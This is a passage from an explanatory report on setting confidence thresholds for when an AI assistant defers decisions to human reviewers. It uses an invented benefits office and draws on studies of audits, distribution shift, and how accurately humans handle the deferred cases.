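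Testing many thresholds makes false approval more likely. If 20 thresholds all had a true error rate of just over 1 percent and the office tested each on its own 299 claims, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64 percent. The chance is lower when all the tests use the same claims, but it can still be above 5 percent. Dividing the 5 percent limit by the number of thresholds is a safe correction. With 20 thresholds, this raises the number of error-free claims needed from 299 to 597.

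Testing in a fixed order avoids this correction. Saeed and colleagues test thresholds from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure, as does Kotte (2026) in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which happens at most 5 percent of the time if each test has 95 percent confidence. But one unlucky failure can end the search. In one of Saeed's runs, the strictest threshold failed and the procedure stopped, although later ones would have passed.

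Kotte also gives a quick way to see whether a target is realistic. If the assistant's overall error rate is μ and the target is α, even a perfect signal has to defer at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the cases. For an error rate of 8 percent and a target of 1 percent, that is 7.1 percent. Real signals need to defer far more. In the earlier discard test, which also started at 8 percent, removing 30 percent of the claims still left 2.3 percent of the rest wrong. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, task, signal and strict target, and the most successful of three statistical tests could certify a threshold for only 80 of them.

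### When the cases change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the checked ones. When they do, a threshold carries over well to new cases. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studied models that can abandon an answer partway through, set thresholds on a random half of the data. On the other half, the deferral rate was on average within 1.2 percentage points of the intended rate.

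Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds for an error rate of at most 10 percent, then tested them on cases that had changed. They used nine changed conditions, including new subjects, a different mix of correct answers and reworded options. With three training runs for each model, there were 27 tests per model. The table shows in how many of them the error rate exceeded 10 percent.

| Uncertainty signal | Model with 0.6 billion parameters | Model with 4 billion parameters |
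| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the chosen option | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Score trained to predict errors | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The 27 tests reuse the same questions, so they are not independent, but the choice of signal clearly mattered for the smaller model. After temperature scaling, that model's calibration error was 0.018 on familiar data and averaged 0.087 under the changed conditions. On two tasks with long lists of options, 30 to 60 percent of its answers were wrong even among the 5 percent it was most confident in, so no useful threshold existed for those tasks.

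*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studied models for geospatial data, found that the accuracy gained by deferring the least confident 10 percent of cases shrank to zero as distribution shift became more severe. The gain turned negative for the most overconfident models, which were less accurate on the cases they kept than on the full set.

In 16 tests, Kotte applied a threshold set on one dataset to another where the model's overall error rate was above the target. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 14 of them. A rule that adjusted the threshold after each result did no better. This rule is designed to limit the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. If it defers half the cases and meets a 10 percent limit, 20 percent of the accepted ones can still be wrong. When the data changed gradually, though, the adjustments reduced violations from 60 to 4 percent.

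*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found more encouraging results. Thresholds set on one benchmark of long factual texts were applied to another, and the error stayed broadly in line with the targets. The two benchmarks test similar work, so this was probably a milder change than most of Kotte's. A benefits office can't know in advance which kind of change it will face, so it has to keep checking its threshold.

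### Auditing claims that nobody questioned

Suppose the office defers 1,500 of its 10,000 weekly claims to caseworkers and accepts the assistant's answers on the other 8,500, which caseworkers normally don't see. If new rules make the assistant confidently wrong about a supplement, the mistakes will be among the accepted answers, and the caseworkers' records may look the same as before.

Appeals reveal some of these errors, but they may come months later, and they underrepresent overpayments because a claimant who receives too much may never complain.

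The office can instead check a random sample of accepted claims. Say it checks 200 a week, at a cost of 2,000 euros, and raises an alarm if at least five are wrong. The table shows the chance of an alarm at different true error rates, and the cost of the errors among all 8,500 accepted claims at each rate.

| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in a given week | Weekly cost of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
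| 1% | 5% | 17,000 euros |
| 2% | 37% | 34,000 euros |
| 3% | 72% | 51,000 euros |

If the error rate stays at 1 percent, the office would get two or three false alarms a year. The average wait for an alarm would be 1.4 weeks at an error rate of 3 percent and 2.7 weeks at 2 percent. Pooling four weeks of checks makes a rise to 2 percent easier to detect. With 800 claims and an alarm at 14 errors, the chance of an alarm is about 3 percent if the true error rate is 1 percent and 73 percent if it is 2 percent. The office could use the weekly alarm to catch large jumps and the pooled one to catch slow increases, although running both will give more false alarms than running one.

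Some changes can be detected without checking any answers. Saeed and colleagues tested several automatic detectors on streams of cases. When only the mix of correct answers changed, detectors based on confidence or on the content of the cases caught at most 1 percent of the changes. A detector that compared the mix of the model's answers with its usual mix caught 95 percent for the small model and 99 percent for the larger one, after about 36 cases. The office could similarly monitor the share of claims the assistant refuses. But if the assistant doesn't apply a new supplement and decides claims exactly as before, only an audit will find the mistake.

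### Rare and costly types of claim

A purely random sample contains few claims of any rare type. If 100 of the 8,500 accepted claims concern foreign pensions, an audit of 200 will include two or three of them. Even if a fifth of these claims are wrong, they add only 0.24 percentage points to the overall error rate, which probably won't trigger the alarm.

Suppose the office checks 50 foreign pensions and 150 of the other 8,400 claims. It finds ten errors among the pensions and two among the rest. Each checked pension stands for two claims and each of the others for 56, so the estimated number of errors is

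10 × 2 + 2 × 56 = 132,

or 1.6 percent of the accepted claims. Without the weights, 12 errors in 200 would suggest 6 percent. The rule of five errors no longer works for this sample, so the office needs a separate alarm for each type.

The office should also check large awards more often, because a few large mistakes can outweigh many small ones. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), on estimating total money from administrative records, found that accepting automatic labels for some records can bias the total and invalidate its margin of error. An office that only counts errors could therefore misjudge how much money it has paid out wrongly.

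The office can also adjust its choice of claims as results come in. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) directs experts to the corrections likely to matter most for the final result. It uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at the results. Ordinary intervals no longer provide their stated confidence if the office looks every week and acts as soon as one crosses a limit.

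### Old evidence

Audit results can also arrive late, for instance when a caseworker has to wait for a foreign pension agency to reply. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past results alone can't certify today's error rate. In the proof, two worlds have identical records up to now, but every decision the system is about to automate is right in one and wrong in the other. Any procedure that uses only the records will do the same thing in both.

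The office therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can change. Deng adds an allowance to the measured risk, equal to the assumed maximum change per period times the average age of the evidence. If the office's results are eight weeks old on average and it assumes a rise of at most 0.05 percentage points a week, the allowance is 0.4 percentage points. To promise an error rate of at most 1 percent today, it has to show that the past rate was at most 0.6 percent, which takes 498 error-free claims instead of 299. The data can't confirm the assumed limit, so the office has to set it before looking at the results.

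Deng tested the method on three financial-crime datasets with simulated audits. Under the assumption of no change over time, it automated 84, 67 and 81 percent of cases, while total reviews, including audits, came to 24, 46 and 43 percent. The system took longer to gather enough evidence to automate anything when there were few audits, but very many audits eventually increased the workload.

### After an alarm

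After an alarm, the office first has to find the claims whose risk has risen above 5 percent. The alarm alone isn't a reason to stop automating. At a true error rate of 3 percent, the 8,500 accepted claims contain 255 errors, which cost 51,000 euros a week, while reviewing all the claims would cost 85,000 euros.

It can start by checking another 200 random claims, since the chance of two false alarms in a row is only about 0.3 percent if the true error rate is 1 percent. It can then compare error rates by type of claim. Suppose the whole increase comes from 1,000 housing claims affected by a new rule, and 18 percent of those claims are now wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost 10,000 euros and prevent errors worth 36,000 euros. Deng's method similarly returns any range of scores without enough recent evidence to human review.

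A stricter threshold for all claims is quicker to apply but less reliable. Saeed and colleagues switched to one automatically after an alarm and measured the share of case streams that still had an error rate above 10 percent. On general-knowledge questions, that share fell from 98 to 44 percent for the small model but only from 100 to 84 percent for the larger one. On customer requests that often matched none of the listed options, it rose from 20 to 38 percent for the small model, because the stricter threshold accepted fewer answers but the accepted ones were no less likely to be wrong.

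The lasting fix is to repair the assistant or its instructions, then fit a new correction and threshold on newly checked claims. A small set of new claims may not be enough. Saeed and colleagues certified new thresholds for a 10 percent error target on 160 cases per task. On one task, the two models accepted few answers, and 40 and 27 percent of those were wrong.

### Learning the threshold from daily reviews

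The office could also let the threshold adjust continuously, without a separate round of calibration. The difficulty is selective feedback, because the system learns whether an answer was right only if a person checks it. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, solve this by combining deferral with random spot checks. A person reviews every case below the confidence threshold and each case above it with a small probability γ. Whenever a reviewer finds an error, the threshold changes by

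η × (1 − π − α)/π,

where η is a step size, α is the share of all errors allowed to escape review, and π is the chance that this case had of being reviewed.

Suppose α and γ are both 10 percent and η is 0.01. An error in a deferred claim was certain to be reviewed, so it lowers the threshold by 0.001. An error found in a spot check had only a 10 percent chance of review and represents about nine others that nobody reviewed, so it raises the threshold by 0.08. These changes balance when 10 percent of all errors escape. If the assistant makes 800 errors a week, 80 escape, or 0.9 percent of 8,500 accepted claims.

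Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected total number of errors. With these settings and 8,000 errors over ten weeks, the difference is at most 1.4 percentage points, no matter how the data change or how bad the confidence scores are. Poor scores only lead to more reviews. The method requires about 850 spot checks a week, which cost 8,500 euros.

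The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, because the number of errors is in the formula's denominator. It also depends on updating the threshold often. If the office changed the threshold only once per weekly batch of 10,000 claims, 1/γ in the formula would become 10,000/γ, and after ten weeks the bound would still be above 100 percent. In tests on screening harmful answers, annotating interviews and labelling data, the share of errors that escaped generally stayed close to the target. On one set of deliberately disguised harmful requests, that share was slightly above the target for two of the three methods tested.

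Reviewers also have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) counts the delay to later cases as part of the cost of a deferral. Under this rule, the office's assistant defers a claim if (1 − p) × 200 is more than 10 euros plus the expected cost of the added delay. If a backlog raises the expected cost of that delay to 6 euros, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.92, and the assistant keeps some claims that it would have deferred on a quiet day.

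The method used by Saketos and colleagues has to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and a simple average of the reviewed claims can be too high. If the true accuracy at one level is 85 percent, the first ten reviewed claims will all be correct about 20 percent of the time. A system that relied on the average would then accept every later claim at that level, so it would never find the errors that would correct its estimate. The method therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, and the system keeps deferring claims at that level until there is enough evidence that the model is reliable.

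The test used simulations of 100,000 questions, with agreement among 20 answers as the signal. On two sets of maths problems, treating agreement as the true chance of being right worked about as well as learning the accuracies. On medical exam questions, where agreement was a weak indicator of accuracy, this approach did far worse. Its extra loss, compared with a policy that knew the true accuracies, was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method.

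The method assumes that the model's accuracy at each level never changes. Once the method accepts all the claims at a level, it gets no more feedback about them, so it can't detect a drop in their accuracy. An office that used it would still need random spot checks of the accepted claims.

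## Finding out whether people do better on the deferred cases

The office's threshold depends on how often caseworkers make mistakes. Suppose senior staff check a random sample of caseworkers' decisions and find that 3 percent are wrong, which puts the threshold at 0.92. That sample covers all kinds of claims, but the claims below 0.92 involve missing papers, foreign pensions and disputed facts, and caseworkers might get 20 percent of them wrong. An error rate of 20 percent would put the threshold at only 0.75.

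Both error rates can be true. If 1,000 of the 10,000 weekly claims fall below 0.92, and caseworkers would get 200 of those and 100 of the other 9,000 wrong, their overall error rate is still 3 percent.

Using the wrong rate is expensive. Suppose the assistant has an error rate of 15 percent on 600 of these claims and 50 percent on the other 400. Deferring a claim costs 10 euros for the review plus an expected 40 euros for caseworker mistakes, or 50 euros in total. Letting the assistant act on one of the 600 costs an expected 30 euros, so deferring them all wastes 12,000 euros a week. Letting it act on one of the 400 costs an expected 100 euros, so those claims should go to caseworkers.

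The 20 percent is also an average, so the office should compare the assistant's error rate with the caseworkers' at several levels of the signal.

### People often find the same cases hard

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of telling whether an animal is present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. On one set of photographs, individual volunteers were right 96.1 percent of the time and the AI 97.2 percent. The AI deferred about 1 percent of images. When 198 people recruited online judged 80 of the deferred images without any information from the AI, they were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

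Some of that drop has other causes. The experiment used online recruits instead of the original volunteers, and the researchers chose the 80 images so that the AI was right on exactly half. A comparison within the experiment is more convincing. When people did not see the AI's answer, they were right on 66.3 percent of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5 percent of those it had misclassified.

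The AI was right on 57.7 percent of all the images it deferred. With the same mix of images, the recruits would have been right on about 60 percent, so paying them to look would have improved accuracy very little.

### Learning to defer

A plain threshold uses only the system's uncertainty estimate. Learning to defer also uses records of what people decided on similar cases to estimate whether the person or the system is more likely to be right. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits this approach to papers from 2018 and 2020, and says it differs from ordinary abstention mainly by modelling the human's performance.

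Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, applied it to medical images with a system called CoDoC, which works like this:

1. Collect past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis.
2. Estimate how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, smoothing the results so that a few odd cases have little influence.
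3. Defer at the scores where the clinician has the advantage. A setting controls how much a missed disease counts compared with a false alarm.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In England two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared | Human readings per case |
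| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Radiologists alone | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the radiologists | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The combination was at least as accurate as the radiologists and required a third of the readings. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI gave more false alarms than the radiologists did.

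A simpler rule may do as well as CoDoC. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed referring mammograms to a radiologist when the algorithm was not certain enough. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with a search for the thresholds that gave the best combined accuracy on past cases. The results were nearly identical when there were plenty of past cases, but CoDoC did better when there were fewer than 1,000. Both methods used the clinicians' records, so the records probably matter more than the choice of method.

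Sometimes no deferral rule helps. The researchers also tested five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Dhaka. For three of them, CoDoC reduced false alarms, with a human reading one in every three or four cases. The other two were clearly better than the radiologists, and deferral brought no improvement. To see whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and tuned it on the test cases themselves, but this gained almost nothing. The office could run the same check on past claims before building anything, because if the best rule in hindsight hardly saves money, a rule chosen without hindsight won't either.

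Learning to defer has a clearer advantage when experts have different strengths. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used image labels from three groups of people, each reliable on different kinds of picture. The learned rule was more accurate than a simple rule that deferred whenever confidence was below 0.5 and picked a group at random. The simple rule was easy to beat because it ignored the differences in expertise, which the researchers had added themselves. An office that already sends foreign pension cases to a pensions specialist gets some of the same benefit without a learned rule.

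A learned rule can also fail when the cases change, as the learned systems in Wundram and Baumgartner's glaucoma test did on noisy images.

### Mammograms that AI reads only when it is confident

A larger screening study checked whether people did better on the deferred cases. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes work by Sarah Verboom and colleagues on 41,469 Dutch screening exams from 2003 to 2018. Their AI gave each exam a probability of cancer and an uncertainty estimate. If the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam. The researchers set the probability and uncertainty thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

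The AI decided 38 percent of exams alone. Together, the AI and radiologists found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for radiologists alone, and recalled about the same number of women. The AI's AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the rest.

*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a longer account of the same study, compares the AI with radiologists separately on uncertain and certain exams. On the uncertain exams, the AI detected fewer cancers than the radiologists at the same rate of false alarms. On the certain exams, the AI detected 85.4 percent of cancers and the radiologists 88.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Deferral therefore sent radiologists the exams on which they outperformed the AI. Under a rule that ignored uncertainty and deferred the exams with the highest cancer scores, radiologists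 had to read 91.1 percent of exams to achieve similar results.

The study reused past readings, so it couldn't show how radiologists would behave if the AI removed the easier exams. It also didn't measure reading time. Dense breasts were more common in the uncertain exams, and if those exams take longer to read, removing 38 percent of exams would save less than 38 percent of the work.

### When the human's answer is the answer key

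The evidence is weaker when researchers have no independent record of the correct answers. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicted which drugs doctors in Uganda would prescribe to children with epilepsy. The model learned from 50 patients by revising its own instructions, and the uncertainty signal was the agreement among successive versions of those instructions.

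On records from a second group of patients, the model's first choice matched the doctor's prescription in 75 percent of cases. It matched in 95 percent of the most confident half and 99 percent of the most confident quarter. It therefore matched in about 55 percent of the less confident half, so the confidence signal separates the cases well.

But the study can't show that specialists would do better on the deferred cases, because it counts the treating doctor as right every time. Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge that a prescription that matches the doctor's may not be the best one, since doctors also have to consider which drugs are available and affordable. A benefits office that used its caseworkers' old decisions as the correct answers would have the same problem, because the caseworkers' measured error rate would be zero.

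### What people do when the system defers

Studies that replay old decisions assume that people handle a deferred case as if no AI were involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine patients with severe breathing problems, which could have any combination of three causes, each with its own treatment. They treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw the AI's score for every cause, while the other half saw a message that the model deferred to them wherever its prediction was likely to mislead.

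These are the results for the predictions that the system withheld or would have withheld:

| | No AI | AI's predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with a notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the notice to mean that the AI had found nothing, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The causes the AI did score may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced group also included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

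The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so 89 percent of the withheld predictions were wrong. A real uncertainty signal would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

The office could face the same risk if its assistant settled the housing part of a claim and deferred the disability part. If a wrong refusal costs 400 euros, an 11-percentage-point rise in missed entitlements costs an average of 44 euros per qualifying claimant, more than four times the price of the review.

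In the Serengeti experiment, people were more accurate when told that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues gave each person some images with no message, some with a notice that the AI had deferred, some with its answer and some with both. Accuracy was 61.9 percent with the notice alone and 58.4 percent with no message. People may have concentrated harder once they knew an image was difficult. The AI had withheld its whole answer on these images, while Jabbour's clinicians had to work with an AI's answers on some causes and no answer on others. This difference may explain why the notice had different effects in the two studies.

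In the Serengeti experiment, showing people the AI's answer reduced their accuracy. Compared with no message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images the AI had misclassified. People already tended to get the first group right without seeing the AI's answer, so there was less room for improvement.

That doesn't settle whether the benefits office should show caseworkers the AI's answer. Going by those two figures, showing it would neither help nor hurt on average if the AI were right on 63 percent of deferred cases. The AI was right on a smaller share of the deferred Serengeti images. In the ten-claim example, the assistant was right on 85 percent of the claims worth deferring, so its answer might help caseworkers on average while making them more likely to repeat its mistakes. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza,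 Campagner and Tontini, describes some clinicians relying too much on an AI's second opinion and others too little. The office should try the screen with and without the answer and compare the cost of the errors.

### Telling caseworkers where to look

A caseworker may do better when told what looks wrong in a claim than when the whole claim is marked "uncertain". Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated two review strategies for the US food assistance programme, using federal audits that record what went wrong in each case. One strategy sends reviewers the cases that a statistical model rates as most likely to contain an error. The other adds an AI that flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Under the main assumptions, using the risk model alone cost about seven times as much as using both.

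The simulation assumes that checking one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50 percent chance of correcting any errors there. Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80 percent of the time. Since 80 percent of flags mark real errors, 64 percent of flag checks correct an error, or about one correction every eight minutes. If one in five of the unflagged parts contained an error, each correction there would take 100 minutes on average.

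These success rates are guesses, and nobody has measured how well such an AI would work. The simulation's twenty minutes for an ordinary check may also be too high, since experienced caseworkers in one state checked both earned and unearned income in under five. Chohlas-Wood reports that the conclusions largely hold with other review times and success rates. The flags also can't reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned.

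The simulation treats review as correction, which changes the office's threshold. If caseworkers correct a share s of the assistant's errors and never introduce new ones, a review is worth its cost when

s × (1 − p) × 200 > 10.

When s is 50 percent, the threshold is 0.90. If a specific flag raised s to 80 percent and halved the cost of a review to 5 euros, the threshold would rise to 0.97. So giving caseworkers better information can make more claims worth deferring, even if the uncertainty signal stays the same.

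### Rare errors and tired reviewers

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of them on average. Taking a majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because most of them tended to miss the same cells.

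This matters when the office decides how much to defer. In the earlier discard test, the answers were wrong for 40 percent of the first hundred claims but only 8 percent of the third hundred. As the office defers more, caseworkers see a larger share of correct answers and may become worse at finding the wrong ones.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. A fifth of the cells they had to label were cancerous. The app mixed in other cells with known answers and told users whether they had judged those correctly. When half of these feedback cells were cancerous instead of a fifth, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. The office could add old claims with known errors to caseworkers' queues and tell them afterwards what they missed. The office would need to check that caseworkers don't start overturning correct decisions.

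Attention seems to fade quickly after a warning. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They fixed 12 of 24 defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small. Participants also stayed confident after missing defects, so an office can't rely on caseworkers to notice when they are overlooking errors.

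A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Workload can also change the best threshold during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts the cases a person has already handled and defers fewer when that person is likely to be tired. It beat methods that assume constant accuracy, but the tests used simulated experts whose fatigue followed a formula. Real caseworkers may tire differently or recover after a break. The office can check its own records for the effect. If caseworkers get 4 percent of deferred claims wrong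 in the morning and 12 percent in the late afternoon, the threshold should fall from 0.91 to 0.83, or the office should leave the hardest claims until the next morning.

### What a trial should compare

The office needs to test the assistant alone, caseworkers alone and the two together. Caseworkers working alone should not see the assistant's answers or know which claims it would defer. In the combined group, caseworkers should receive only the deferred claims, with the same notice and workload as in normal use. Senior staff who have seen neither answer should establish what each claimant was owed.

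This is how the invented office's results might look, with the 1,000 claims below 0.92 going to caseworkers:

| Arrangement | Reviews | Errors | Weekly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant alone | 0 | 470 | 94,000 euros |
| Caseworkers alone | 10,000 | 300 | 160,000 euros |
| Combination, assuming caseworkers get 3% of deferred claims wrong | 1,000 | 210 | 52,000 euros |
| Combination, assuming they get 20% wrong | 1,000 | 380 | 86,000 euros |
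| Combination, as measured in the trial | 1,000 | 420 | 104,000 euros |

In the trial, caseworkers got 24 percent of the deferred claims wrong and took twice as long on them as on an average claim, so each review cost 20 euros. The assistant and caseworkers together made fewer errors than the assistant alone but cost 10,000 euros more, so an office that counted only errors would have adopted deferral. Deferring only the 400 claims on which the assistant is wrong half the time would reduce the cost to about 81,000 euros, if caseworkers did equally well on those.

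Systems with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. On 10,000 claims, the difference would be 960 reviews, or 9,600 euros a week.

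Random deferral is another useful comparison. Soen and colleagues calculate its accuracy as a straight line between the model's accuracy and the expert's. If the office sent 1,000 claims to caseworkers at random, it could expect 453 errors instead of 470, because caseworkers are more accurate overall. A fall in errors is therefore not enough to show that the uncertainty signal works.

Using the same claims in each group makes the comparison more precise. If the same caseworkers have to judge a claim twice, the office should give them time to forget it in between. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* had radiologists read each mammogram with and without AI, with a six-week gap between sessions.

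The trial also has to be large enough. Suppose caseworkers and the assistant both decide the same 400 deferred claims. If the caseworker alone is right on 60 and the assistant alone is right on 30, caseworkers lead by 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3 points. This is good evidence that they do better, but a 10-euro review pays for itself only if their lead is more than 5 points. At the same rates, the office would need about 1,400 claims for the measured lead to be two standard errors above 5 points.
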